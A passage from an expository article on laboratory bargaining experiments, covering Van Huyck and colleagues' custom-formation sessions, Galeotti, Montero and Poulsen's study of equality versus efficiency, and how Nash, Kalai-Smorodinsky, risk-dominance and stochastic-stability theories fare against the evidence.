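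Starting from the choices in those five rounds, the replicator equation predicted a 60-40 custom in all eight sessions with two groups, and correctly predicted which side the custom would favour in the five where one formed. It was less accurate with a single group, where it predicted a stable mixture with 6/7 of the choices on the safe option and the actual share was about 3/4. Van Huyck and colleagues don't consider the equation a satisfactory account of how people learn, and say that several other adjustment rules would fit their data.

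Neither group earned more under an unequal custom than it would have from a steady 50-50 split. Disadvantaged groups averaged at most 36 cents a round over their sessions, and favoured groups averaged 38 to 50 cents. For evidence from outside the laboratory, the paper cites a 1984 survey of villages in West Bengal, where the ratio of the landlord's share of the crop to the tenant's ranged from 3:1 to 1:3 and only two thirds of the villages divided it equally.

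### Equality against efficiency

When people bargain over a fixed sum, an equal split doesn't reduce the total, so an experiment can't show whether they would still choose it if it did. *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) tested this by giving 112 students at the University of East Anglia 22 bargaining problems, each with two or three possible contracts, such as 50 points for each side or 40 for one and 240 for the other. Partners had two minutes to exchange messages and click on a contract. They got the contract if both clicked on the same one, and nothing otherwise.

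Almost every pair chose the equal contract when it had the largest total payoff. As its total fell behind that of the unequal contracts, fewer pairs chose it, and in some problems more than half settled on an unequal contract. Raising the larger payoff in the unequal contracts made them more popular, even though it also made them more unequal. Pairs mostly avoided an equal contract if another contract was better for both sides.

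When a problem had two unequal contracts that were mirror images of each other, many pairs played rock-paper-scissors in the chat to decide who would get the larger share. The loser almost always kept to the result, although nothing enforced it. In the lamp sale, a shared draw between prices of 0.3 and 0.7 would give each side 0.5 on average, compared with 0.42 in the mixed equilibrium, because both sides would act on the same draw and no sale would fail. Pairs hardly ever used such a draw when the choice was between the equal contract and a single unequal one.

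A larger share of pairs chose the equal contract when it had an unequal one on each side than when there was only one unequal alternative. Galeotti and colleagues call this a compromise effect. It contradicts Nash's condition that removing other options must not change the solution.

### The theories against the evidence

The Michigan experiment is the closest laboratory match to Nash's smoothed game, and every kind of session moved toward the Nash solution. Player I's claims rose if they began below 8.4 and fell if they began above it. Three of Young's assumptions also roughly held: people saw recent claims, responded to them, and had the same information in both roles. But most sessions stopped short of the Nash solution, so predicting the final claims would have required the starting point as well as the theory.

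In a 1975 experiment described by Galeotti and colleagues, Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen had pairs of subjects divide a dollar. In one version, player 1 could receive at most 60 cents. Under that limit, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives player 1 only 37.5 cents, while the Nash solution still gives 50. The subjects split the dollar equally with or without the limit. This is evidence against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, though an equal split is so conspicuous in this game that many other theories would predict it too.

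Risk dominance does surprisingly well in the Texas games, predicting the division that people moved towards in each. Without the safe choice, the product of the two sides' losses is 50 × 50 = 2,500 for the equal split and 60 × 40 = 2,400 for an unequal one, so the equal split narrowly risk-dominates. With the safe choice, a player who abandons the equal split to claim 60 still gets 30 and loses only 20. The equal split's product falls to 20 × 50 = 1,000, and the unequal split risk-dominates. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory, however, selects the equal split in both games, because it puts symmetry and mutual benefit ahead of risk dominance.

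None of these sessions was long enough to test the predictions of stochastic stability, which concern the very long run, after customs have formed and broken down many times. The groups barely had time to form a first custom. In one Texas session, no custom had formed after 45 rounds, and an unequal one appeared only in the next 25.
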